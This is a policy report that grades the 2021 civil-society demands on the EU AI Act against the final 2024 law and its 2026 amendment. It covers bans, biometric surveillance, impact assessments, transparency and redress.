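# The 2021 civil-society statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, measured against the final law

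## What did the groups ask for in 2021, and how did they later score the law?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and amended it in July 2026. It bans a short list of AI practices, sets duties for systems that could endanger people's health, safety or rights, and leaves most other software alone. On 30 November 2021, while the law was still a draft, more than a hundred civil-society organisations published a joint list of the changes they wanted, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (the statement). Some of the same organisations judged what lawmakers had done in 2024 and again in 2026.

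### The draft they wanted to change

The signatories were responding to the draft law that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 21 April 2021 (the 2021 proposal). SCL's *European Commission proposes a risk-based approach to regulate use of AI*, a lawyers' summary, describes its four levels of risk for AI systems: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Systems with unacceptable risk would be illegal. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary, gives examples such as social scoring by governments and talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things. High-risk systems, such as software that scores exams or checks travel documents, would stay legal if they met requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Annex III of the proposal listed many of these uses under eight headings, including employment,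 policing and migration. Limited-risk systems would have transparency duties, while minimal-risk systems such as spam filters and video games would have none.

Most of the duties fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Far fewer fell on the organisation that uses the system, which the statement calls the "user" and the final law calls the "deployer". This division comes from product-safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a product before selling it. The signatories complained about this product-safety basis in 2021, but the final law kept it. *The European Union AI Act* (2024), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, describes the Act as essentially a product safety regulation, a kind of rule that works for products with a single purpose.

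The groups objected that a provider can't foresee every harm, because much of the harm depends on where an organisation uses a system and on whom. They also pointed out that the draft gave no rights to the people affected by these systems. If an algorithm contributed to a decision to refuse someone a benefit, the proposal gave that person no right to demand an explanation or file a complaint.

### The statement and its signatories

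Ten organisations drafted the statement. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, led the work with Access Now, Panoptykon Foundation, epicenter.works, AlgorithmWatch and Bits of Freedom, which also work on digital rights. The other four were the European Disability Forum, Fair Trials (criminal justice), PICUM (undocumented migrants) and ANEC, which represents consumers in the writing of technical standards.

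The list of signatories is much more mixed. It includes Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, the European Anti-Poverty Network, the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance, the Greek Forum of Refugees and the Future of Life Institute. Several signatories came from outside the EU, including groups in Turkey, Canada and the United States. A coalition this wide could agree only on a minimum, and a note under the list calls the text a "baseline agreement" that some signatories would take further.

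The number of signatories varies between copies of the statement. The body of the text gives 114, but the numbered list beneath it has 120 names. The European Disability Forum's *Civil society and EDF call on the EU to put fundamental rights* (2021), a release from the same day, lists 115, leaving out Human Rights Watch and four others. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) counts EDRi "and 119" more, above a web list of 124. Access Now's *Artificial Intelligence Act* page, an index of its publications on the law, gives "over 110" besides Access Now itself. The likeliest explanation is that organisations kept signing and nobody corrected the number in the text.

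The statement has nine goals, and under them 30 recommendations.

| Goal | Recommendations | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flexible approach to risk | 4 | A way to update every risk list, including the list of bans, and to add new areas to Annex III |
| 2. Prohibitions | 5 | Wider bans, covering social scoring, emotion recognition, crime prediction, risk profiling of migrants, and remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by face or body) |
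| 3. Duties on deployers | 3 | A fundamental rights impact assessment, a written study of how a system may affect people's rights, before any high-risk use |
| 4. Public transparency | 5 | Registration of every high-risk use in a public EU database, and notice to the people affected |
| 5. Rights and redress | 3 | A right to an explanation, a right to a remedy, and complaints by public interest organisations |
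| 6. Accessibility | 1 | Accessibility requirements for all AI systems, whatever their risk level |
| 7. Environment | 1 | Public figures on the resources that AI systems consume and the greenhouse gases they cause |
| 8. Standards | 4 | Harmonised standards (technical standards from European standards bodies) limited to technical matters, with civil society at the table |
| 9. An Act that works for everyone | 4 | Privacy for persons with disabilities, no exemption for the EU's own large databases, funded enforcers, and the same rules for AI that affects people abroad |

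The 30 recommendations are the statement's main bullet points, and they vary greatly in weight. One contains five separate bans, while another asks for the public database to be user-friendly and machine-readable.

### From draft to law

Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, both had to agree to the text. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members who steered it through Parliament, published their draft report on 20 April 2022, according to a Council document. The European Disability Forum's *Civil society and EDF reacts to European Parliament's Artificial Intelligence Act draft* (2022) dates the groups' joint evaluation of that report to 4 May and lists eight of the ten organisations that drafted the 2021 statement among its publishers. The evaluation, Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022), judged the draft against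 the nine goals, but no later scorecard used them as its measure.

In May 2023 Parliament's two lead committees backed a much stricter text by 84 votes to 7, with bans on biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* release. SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) reports that the full Parliament adopted its own version of that text as its negotiating position in June, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The June vote was the high point of the campaign, and Access Now welcomed it as a victory for fundamental rights, though not for migrants at the borders.

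The law then went to trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text of an EU law. The negotiators announced a deal shortly before midnight on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Access Now complained in *Human rights protections…with exceptions* (2023) that there was no definitive legal text yet. The first reactions therefore relied largely on press releases and statements. Parliament approved the finished text on 13 March 2024, according to its release *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, according to the scholarly chapter *The European Union's AI Act*.

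Two years later, lawmakers amended the Act through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the 2026 amendment), which postponed the duties for high-risk systems, among other changes. Negotiators agreed on it on 7 May 2026, Parliament adopted it on 16 June, and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position & EDF Warns on Potential* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

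### The scorecards

Access Now criticised the AI Act on 13 March 2024, the day Parliament approved the text. Its press release was titled "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement", and the organisation summed up its complaint as "loopholes and exemptions". The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act is 'full of loopholes, carve-outs and exceptions'* quotes Access Now calling the law "an unambitious piece of product safety legislation". EDRi (2024) was equally critical that day and compared the law's bans to Swiss cheese.

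The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition assessed the law on migration. It formed in February 2023 to press for the protection of migrants and racialised people in the Act, and its members include Access Now, EDRi, PICUM, other organisations and three individual experts. In *A dangerous precedent* (2024), written after the same vote, the coalition granted that the Act "takes positive steps in other areas" but concluded that it creates a separate and weaker legal regime for police, border and security authorities.

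The European Disability Forum gave the mildest of the March verdicts, focusing mainly on accessibility. Its *AI Act agreement* calls the outcome a "partial win on accessibility" because high-risk systems will have to meet accessibility requirements, but agrees with the other groups that the Act does not go far enough on human rights. The page is undated and refers only to the institutions' agreement, without naming a version of the text. The Forum's list of publications, *Disability Inclusive Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, places it in March 2024.

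On 3 April 2024 the coalition published its joint assessment, *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) (the round-up). Eleven named people wrote it, from organisations including EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). They worked from the text dated 6 March 2024 and warned that small changes might follow. Overall, they judged that the EU had missed many opportunities to protect people's rights, but they claimed several successes for the campaign, including impact assessments.

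ECNL published another analysis that day with Liberties, which had not signed the statement, and the European Civic Forum. ECNL's *Packed with loopholes* (2024) addresses the narrower question of whether the Act, as Parliament approved it on 13 March, protects the rule of law and civic space, meaning people's freedom to organise, protest and speak. The three organisations concluded that it does not, and that it puts the interests of industry, security services and police first. They did credit the Act with high standards for the technical development of AI systems.

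EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (June 2026) is the last scorecard, a joint paper by nine organisations, including Access Now, Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and ECNL. It covers the amendment that negotiators agreed on 7 May. The organisations called the amendment a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply" and urged members of Parliament to vote it down, though they noted that it kept impact assessments.

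All these verdicts agree, but they are not independent. Access Now and EDRi were involved in most of them. ECNL's analysis and the round-up share whole sentences on national security, and Karolina Iwańska of ECNL contributed to the round-up. Their agreement is good evidence of what the coalition thought, but weaker evidence about the law than six separate assessments would be. Whether they were right has to be checked against the legal text.

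### How the yardstick moved

The round-up is the closest thing to an official answer to the statement. It is a narrative organised under three headings rather than the nine goals. The headings cover accountability and redress for affected people, limits on state surveillance, and industry lobbying together with the environment. Much of the 2021 list reappears in a different order, but the round-up omits most of the standards goal and the first recommendation of 2021, a way to add new systems to the list of bans. ANEC, the drafter that specialised in standards, is not among its named contributors, which may be part of the reason. We therefore can't infer from a recommendation's absence whether lawmakers accepted it.

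The round-up also criticised the law for things the statement never mentions, including the exemption for AI used solely for national security and the rule that lets providers decide their own Annex III system is not high-risk. These criticisms are fair, since the signatories could not have objected in 2021 to clauses that did not yet exist. Under the 2021 proposal, every use in Annex III carried the high-risk duties, and Access Now traced the self-exemption to later lobbying by industry and governments. ECNL and its partners wrote that the national security exemption was added at the end of the trilogue. Both clauses greatly affect how well the Act protects people, but neither shows that lawmakers refused a request in the statement.

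The groups' verdicts depended just as much on which text they used for comparison. In December 2023 AlgorithmWatch compared the deal with the Commission's original draft and found "big wins", weakened by major loopholes. Access Now compared the deal's ban on emotion recognition with Parliament's version of June 2023 and found that it no longer covered police and border authorities. Both were right, because the final law is closer to the groups' demands than the Commission's draft was, but further from them than Parliament's position. The June 2026 paper compared the amendment with the Act of 2024, which several of the groups behind the paper had called a failure two years earlier, and sought to defend the Act's "limited achievements".

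### Three grades

The scorecards contain no marks, so the three grades below are this report's, not the signatories'. A recommendation is met if the Act does what the statement asked, partly met if the Act does some of it or does it with exceptions, and not met if the Act does none of it.

Accessibility shows why the law has to be measured against the wording of 2021. The round-up says the Act "fulfills our call", but its next sentence expresses regret that the requirement covers only high-risk systems. The 2021 statement had asked for accessibility "irrespective of level of risk", so the recommendation was partly met, which is also how the Disability Forum saw it.

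In the grading, a duty counts as soon as it is in the law, even if it applies only from a later date. Where the 2026 amendment changes a grade, both the earlier grade and the new one are shown. The national security exemption does not count against individual recommendations, because it applies to the whole Act and counting it would mean that no recommendation about the use of AI could be fully met.

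## Which of the bans they asked for became law?

Lawmakers partly adopted four of the five recommendations on bans and rejected the other, which was to drop the harm test for manipulative systems.

All the bans are in Article 5. The 2021 proposal had four: manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live remote biometric identification by police. The final law, the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024), has eight. It adds bans on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, crime prediction, and building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or security cameras. The statement called for the first three of these bans but did not mention scraping.

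| What the signatories wanted | 2021 proposal | Final law | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm test for manipulative and exploitative systems | Ban applies only if physical or psychological harm is likely | Ban applies only if significant harm is reasonably likely | Not met |
| Protection for every vulnerability, including gender, ethnic origin, health and migration status | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, a specific social or economic situation | Partly met |
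| A social scoring ban that covers private actors and has fewer limiting criteria | Public authorities only; scores of "trustworthiness" over a certain period | Everyone; no mention of trustworthiness, but the period remains | Partly met |
| A ban on remote biometric identification by anyone, live or recorded, without exceptions | Ban on live use by police in public places, with three exceptions | The same ban, with three redrawn exceptions and more safeguards; limits on recorded footage in Article 26(10) | Partly met |
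| Five further bans | None | Parts of four; nothing on migration control | Partly met |

### Manipulation, vulnerability and social scoring

The 2021 proposal would have banned a system that distorted someone's behaviour only if it was also likely to harm somebody. The signatories replied that distorting a person's behaviour is already a harm, because it undermines their autonomy. Lawmakers kept the harm test but changed its wording. The harm no longer has to be physical or psychological, so a financial loss could count, but it must be "significant". Lawmakers also widened the ban in ways the statement had not requested. It now covers deliberately deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and a system can be banned for its effect, whatever its objective. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) still exclude manipulative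 systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, an outcome the signatories wanted to avoid.

The civil-society groups got more of what they wanted on vulnerability and social scoring, though not all of this was due to them. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text from the Slovenian presidency, is dated 29 November 2021, a day before the statement came out. It already protected people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation, and it extended the scoring ban to private actors.

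The ban on social scoring remains fairly narrow. It applies only when a score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A company that scores customers on their behaviour and treats them proportionately, in the same context, does not break the ban.

### Live facial recognition

The signatories, including Amnesty International, wanted four changes to the draft ban on remote biometric identification. They wanted it to apply to everyone instead of only the police, to cover recordings as well as live video, to cover the sale of systems that would foreseeably be used in banned ways, and to have no exceptions.

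In June 2023, Parliament voted for most of the ban the statement had asked for. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) reports that Parliament's version banned live identification in public places outright. Police could identify people from recordings only to prosecute serious crimes, and only after a judge had authorised it. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reports that members rejected amendments on the subject from the centre-right European People's Party.

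Negotiators restored the exceptions in the trilogue. Under the final text, police may use live identification in public places to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find or identify a suspect in a crime on a fixed list, which includes murder and terrorism, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

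Several conditions apply:

- Police must be looking for a particular person, although the cameras will scan everyone who passes.
- They must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system.
- A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency police may start at once, but they must request approval within 24 hours, and if the answer is no they must stop and delete the data.
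- Nobody may take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely because the system found a match.
- Police must notify two supervisory authorities of each use, and the Commission publishes annual reports based on national totals.

Some of these rules are stricter than the 2021 proposal, which set the sentence threshold at three years and let police request approval during or after the use in urgent cases. The final law lets police postpone registration and approval in urgent cases, but approval still depends on a completed impact assessment. At most, police could start before finishing the assessment. ECNL and its partners wrote that police could skip it in such cases, which the law doesn't quite allow.

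In the Act's preamble, lawmakers justify the exceptions as narrowly defined situations in which a substantial public interest outweighs the risks. Article 5 therefore requires police to consider how serious the harm would be if they did not use the system.

Amnesty International and its partners replied in the round-up that the Act "paves the way to legalise" some uses for the first time in the EU. ECNL's analysis explains that national authorities had already prohibited particular uses of facial recognition under data protection law, but governments could now pass laws to legitimise those uses.

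Police can use the exceptions only if their member state passes its own law allowing it, and a state may choose stricter rules or no exceptions at all. But a government that wants such a law can now use the Act as a template and argue that the EU has already accepted the principle. The signatories' objection is a sound prediction about politics, even if "legalise" overstates the Act's direct legal effect.

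The ban has other limits besides its exceptions. It applies only to law enforcement, so a shop or stadium that scans faces for its own purposes is subject to data protection law instead. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers only the use of these systems, so companies may still sell them. Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from EU justice policy and may decide not to apply the ban.

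### Recorded footage

The Act classifies identifying people from recordings as high-risk but does not ban it. Under Article 26(10), police searching for a suspect or a convicted person need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need approval to make a first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Each search must be necessary for investigating a specific offence, but the Act doesn't restrict these searches to a list of serious crimes, as it does for live use.

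The article also forbids police to use these systems in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of a crime or a missing person. This is the only part of the statement's recommendation on biometric identification that lawmakers adopted. It is a weak basis for "partly met", but the signatories asked for a ban on recorded uses and the Act forbids some of them. The round-up's claim that the practice "is not banned at all" is therefore slightly overstated.

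Its other complaint is that Article 26(10) requires only suspicion of any crime, a lower threshold than data protection law sets. That description is fair, but the Act leaves the data protection rules for police in force, so the stricter test still applies alongside the new one. The danger is that police forces will treat the weaker rule as the only one.

Police don't have to follow Article 26(10) yet. It applies from 2 December 2027 under an amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). For systems that public authorities already have by that date, the deadline is 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly before the deadline.

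### The five further bans

| Ban demanded | What the Act bans | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Inferring people's emotions at work and in education | Medical and safety uses in those places; all uses elsewhere, including by police and at borders |
| Biometric categorisation in public places or by protected characteristics | Sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religion or beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Sorting by other characteristics, such as gender identity; labelling of lawfully acquired datasets; some police uses |
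| Inferring character or beliefs from people's bodies ("AI physiognomy") | Inferring political or religious beliefs, under the categorisation ban | Most inferences about personality |
| Crime prediction by police and courts | Predicting that a person will offend, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Predictions about places; support for a human assessment that already rests on facts |
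| Profiling in migration control that restricts asylum or prejudices fair procedures | Nothing specific | Risk assessment of visa and asylum applicants, as a high-risk use |

The crime prediction ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, so a police force that combines a personality profile with other relevant information may fall outside it. The Commission's guidelines also exclude predictions about neighbourhoods, companies and administrative offences from the ban.

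A complete ban on emotion recognition had been dropped before the trilogue. After Parliament's vote in June 2023, EDRi welcomed a ban "in key sectors" (EUbusiness, 2023), which the trilogue then narrowed to work and education.

The signatories made one gain that their scorecards omit. They wanted these bans to cover physical, physiological and behavioural data in general, but the 2021 proposal counted data as biometric only if they allowed or confirmed a person's unique identification. The final definition drops that condition, so a system that infers stress from someone's heartbeat can fall under the ban on inferring emotions at work even if the heartbeat could never identify them.

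The Act bans emotion recognition only in work and education and allows it for police and migration authorities (Article 5(1)(f)). The ban on biometric categorisation (Article 5(1)(g)) applies everywhere and has no exception for migration authorities. Amnesty International and its partners misdescribe this second ban in their round-up, where they write that it also covers only work and education and leaves police and migration authorities free to use the technology. ECNL's analysis distinguishes between the two bans.

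The scope of the police exception to the categorisation ban is less clear. The clause exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". ECNL and its partners read this as a blanket exception for police. In the overview at the start of its guidelines, the Commission treats police work as one setting in which labelling datasets is allowed, which would make the exception much narrower. The wording allows either reading, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

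### Migration control

The demand for a migration ban failed earlier than the others. Parliament left it out of its June 2023 position (Access Now, *Historic vote in the European Parliament*, 2023), so negotiators had no parliamentary text on the subject to concede in the trilogue.

ECNL and its partners point to evidence that risk assessment systems for asylum seekers and migrants discriminate. They also warn that authorities could use forecasts of migration movements to help push people back at the border. The Act treats many migration systems as high-risk, so duties will apply to them. However, the authorities' registrations of these systems will be secret, and the duties will apply to the EU's own migration databases only after a long delay.

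The round-up's broader claim that none of the bans "meaningfully apply" to migration is too strong. The bans on social scoring, face scraping and sensitive biometric categorisation bind border authorities like everyone else. Frontex, the EU's border agency, also falls under the Act, according to the Commission's guidelines. But the Act has no ban aimed at what migration authorities do, such as scoring the risk that an applicant poses.

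### The national security exemption

Under Article 2(3), the Act, including its bans, does not apply to AI developed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private company.

The member states argued that the power to regulate national security was theirs rather than the EU's. In its text of 29 November 2021, the Slovenian presidency added an explicit exclusion, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Governments had therefore wanted the exemption for two years before they secured it. The signatories may not have known about the exclusion in 2021, since the document had restricted circulation.

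Both the round-up and ECNL's analysis argue that such a broad exemption conflicts with the case law of the Court of Justice. In their view, national security can justify an exception, but a government has to show this case by case and respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission's own guidelines quote a ruling that supports this view, *Privacy International* (2020), in which the Court held that a national measure to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

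The ruling doesn't settle the matter, because it stops a government from exempting itself from an EU law that applies. In the Act, the EU's lawmakers wrote the exemption into the law, and it is much harder to argue that they were obliged to regulate intelligence agencies. The signatories have a stronger case under the Charter than on the Act's scope, but a court would have to decide how strong it is.

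The guidelines narrow the exemption in practice. The Court's definition of national security covers threats such as terrorism that could seriously destabilise a country, but not road safety or the running of the courts. A company that sells the same facial recognition system to police and to an intelligence agency has to comply with the Act, and so do police who use AI to prevent or investigate crime. An intelligence agency that uses live facial recognition to gather intelligence is exempt, so the signatories' warning about mass surveillance holds in that case. ECNL and its partners add that it is unclear how anyone could check whether a government's appeal to national security is genuine.

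### The bans in force

The eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published guidelines on them two days later, and BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) dates their formal adoption to July. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The paper calls supervision "highly fragmented and decentralized". The rules on fines took effect only in August 2025, six months after the bans, and each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. In the 2026 amendment, lawmakers acknowledged delays in setting up the national authorities meant to enforce the Act.

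In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban events such as Budapest Pride and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending a banned assembly was a petty offence punishable by a fine, far below the Act's four-year threshold. Live identification of people merely for marching would therefore break Article 5.

If police took photographs and searched a database afterwards, however, they would be using recordings, and Article 5 would not apply. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, to stop police evading the ban by waiting a little, but it doesn't say how short the delay must be. Rights groups argued that the Hungarian system was fast enough to count as real-time.

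ECNL and its partners warned in 2024 that police might use the exceptions to identify protesters. The Hungarian law exposed a different weakness, which is that the line between live and recorded use is unclear. Article 26(10) did not yet apply at the time. The Pride march went ahead in June 2025 despite a police ban, and police later said they would not take action against participants, so the march did not settle where that line falls.

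### Two bans the statement never asked for

The 2026 amendment left the eight bans unchanged and added two, which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. It targets "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

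A provider breaks these bans if it sells a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks them if a system it sells foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to produce such material.

EDRi and eight other organisations accepted that the harms are severe but objected to the lawmakers' approach. They feared that the ban on intimate material relies on vague ideas of intimacy and would lead companies to filter too much, at the expense of sex workers, sexual health information and consenting adults. They also argued that the ban should focus on consent rather than body parts and identifiability, and that providers should not be liable merely because someone can jailbreak a general-purpose system.

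The final text addresses some of these concerns by making consent an express part of the ban and by not holding providers with reasonable safeguards liable for every misuse. The worry about over-filtering is harder to dismiss, because providers may face a large fine for blocking too little but no penalty under the new bans for blocking too much.

The organisations objected that lawmakers had added the bans to a package meant for technical simplification, without properly consulting the people affected. They pointed out that the Act already provided for an annual review of the list of bans, under Article 112. They also thought the choice was political, since a popular ban made a deregulatory package look protective. Emotion recognition by police and border authorities stayed legal, although the signatories had wanted it banned since 2021.

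## What can people affected by an AI system now find out and contest?

From December 2027, when the rules on high-risk systems start to apply, a person refused a welfare benefit with the help of AI will have the right to find out that a system was involved, read a public summary of its risks, demand an explanation and complain to a regulator. A traveller whom a border-control system flags as a security or migration risk will formally have most of these rights, but she won't find the system in any public record. Annex III lists both kinds of system as high-risk.

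Goals 3 to 6 of the statement contain 12 recommendations on these matters. Lawmakers met one, partly met ten and rejected one.

| What the signatories wanted | Final law | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| An impact assessment before any high-risk use | Required of public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance pricing | Partly met |
| Deployers verify that a system complies before using it | Public authorities may not use a system they find unregistered | Partly met |
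| Deployers upload the assessment to the EU database | Public authorities publish a summary, except in policing and migration | Partly met |
| Deployers register every high-risk use | Public authorities only; police and migration entries are not public | Partly met |
| Providers publish design specifications | A concise description of the data used and the operating logic | Partly met |
| A user-friendly, accessible and machine-readable database | Required by Article 71 | Met |
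| Detailed notice to people affected by any high-risk system | Notice that a system is in use, for decisions about people | Partly met |
| No crime-fighting exemptions from the transparency rules | Exemptions kept in Article 50 | Not met |
| A right not to be subject to unlawful systems, and a right to an explanation | An explanation of some decisions | Partly met |
| An effective remedy for individuals and groups | Collective actions for consumers; otherwise existing law | Partly met |
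| Complaints by public interest organisations that trigger an investigation | Anyone may complain, but no automatic investigation | Partly met |
| Accessibility at every level of risk | Required for high-risk systems, voluntary for most others | Partly met |

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The coalition's clearest gain is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which the 2021 proposal lacked. Amnesty International and the other signatories wanted deployers to assess the effects on people's rights, accessibility, the environment and the wider public interest before every high-risk use. Parliament included an assessment in its position of June 2023, and a version of it became Article 27 after the trilogue. The groups' claim of credit in the round-up is plausible, since they had asked for the assessment by name 18 months before Parliament voted.

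Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or price life and health insurance. Welfare offices and border authorities must therefore carry one out. A private employer that uses AI to filter job applications usually doesn't have to, even though recruitment is on the Annex III list. Critical infrastructure and high-risk systems covered by product-safety law, such as medical devices, are also exempt.

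The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain how staff will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The list of required items does not include accessibility or the environment, which the signatories wanted covered.

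Amnesty International and its partners object that deployers don't have to judge whether the risks are acceptable under fundamental rights law, or prevent them where possible. They say deployers only have to plan what to do after harm has happened. This criticism is slightly unfair, because human oversight is meant to catch mistakes before they hurt anyone. But Article 27 doesn't require a welfare office to abandon a system if its own assessment predicts discrimination. To force the office to do so, a claimant would have to rely on other law, such as the EU Charter or the rules against discrimination.

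Late in the talks, negotiators also removed a requirement to involve civil society and affected people, according to the round-up. The welfare office can therefore assess the effect on claimants without speaking to any of them. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, which weakens the signatories' reason for giving deployers the task.

After completing the assessment, the deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems. Deployers are exempt from this step only when the regulator has authorised a system for a limited period before the usual checks on it are complete. The round-up's warning that deployers can escape this step for "exceptional reasons of public security" makes the exemption sound broader than it is.

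The penalties are a more serious weakness, which the round-up doesn't mention. The European Union set fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for deployers that break their general duties under Article 26, but its list of fines leaves out Article 27. Each member state therefore decides what happens to a deployer that skips the assessment Article 27 requires.

### Cross-references and the missing template

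Many deployers already have to write a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data. The 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, lets them refer to the relevant parts of that document, or copy them into the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), where it already meets a requirement of Article 27.

EDRi and its partners accept that cross-referencing can avoid duplication, but they fear that some deployers will cite the data protection assessment for everything and never do the rest. A data protection assessment covers risks from the use of personal data, and the groups say that most organisations concentrate on data security in practice. A welfare system can also harm people through its design, or because it automates a decision that needed human judgment. The amendment allows a cross-reference only where the data protection assessment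 already meets the requirement, so it doesn't permit the shortcut the groups describe, but regulators may not notice when a deployer takes it anyway.

Much therefore depends on the form that deployers fill in. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps implement and supervise the Act, must develop this form, a template questionnaire. In June 2026 EDRi and its partners still described the template as forthcoming. The amendment adopted the following month repeats that the office must develop it, adds that it must allow cross-references, and sets no deadline. Deployers will need the template by December 2027 because they have to submit the completed form to the regulator.

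### What the public database shows

The 2021 proposal provided for a public EU database of high-risk systems but would have required only providers to register. The public could have seen which systems existed, but not who was using them or for what. Under Article 49 of the final law, public authorities and anyone acting on their behalf must also register each system they use.

According to the round-up, the provider enters the system's purpose and a concise description of the information it uses and how it works. The authority adds summaries of its fundamental rights impact assessment and its data protection assessment. The claimant could read this before deciding whether to challenge the refusal. The signatories had also wanted providers to publish the design specifications, including the key design and optimisation choices, but she would not see those.

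Private deployers don't have to register. A bank must assess how its credit-scoring system affects people's rights and send the results to the regulator, but the Act doesn't require it to show its customers even a summary.

If a public authority finds that a system is not in the database, it may not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor. This is the closest the Act comes to meeting the demand that deployers verify a system's compliance before using it. Registration shows only that the provider has filled in an entry, so rating this demand "partly met" is generous.

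Lawmakers adopted the recommendation on the database's format. Under Article 71, the public information should be easy to navigate and machine-readable, and the database must be user-friendly and follow the applicable accessibility rules.

The traveller would find nothing in the public database, because entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national regulators can open. Even there, the authority doesn't have to include the summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment. On this point the final law is less open than the Commission's draft, under which providers of border systems would have registered in the same public database as everyone else.

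Police and border authorities can argue for secrecy because people could use details of a system to evade it. That is a reason to withhold how a system selects travellers for extra checks, but a much weaker reason to hide that an authority uses such a system at all. Journalists and researchers would need to know that the system is in use before they could ask further questions about it.

### Notice that a system is in use

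Few people who are refused a benefit will think to search an EU database, so Article 26(11) may be more useful to them. It requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system. The statement had asked for such a duty, but the round-up omits it.

The signatories wanted the notice to name the operator, describe the system's purpose, mention the right to an explanation and link to the database entry. Article 26(11) lists none of these details. A welfare office that writes "we used an AI system in this decision" would comply with the article's wording, but the claimant would have to find out the rest herself.

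The traveller is entitled to notice too. Article 26(11) makes a special rule only for law enforcement, not for migration or border control. In law enforcement, the EU's data protection directive for police determines what people must be told. An authority can therefore keep its system out of the public database but must still tell a traveller that the system helped decide whether to let her in. If it uses the system to look for criminals, the police rules apply. The round-up is right that the public won't learn of these systems from the database, but some of the people they affect should be told directly.

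Workers have an additional right. Employers must inform them and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

Lawmakers rejected the signatories' request to end the crime-fighting exemptions from the Act's other transparency rules. Under Article 50, people must normally be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data, and when an image is a deepfake. These duties don't apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. For chatbots, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, the exemption is subject to "appropriate safeguards", and people must still be told when they are using a chatbot to report a crime.

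### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

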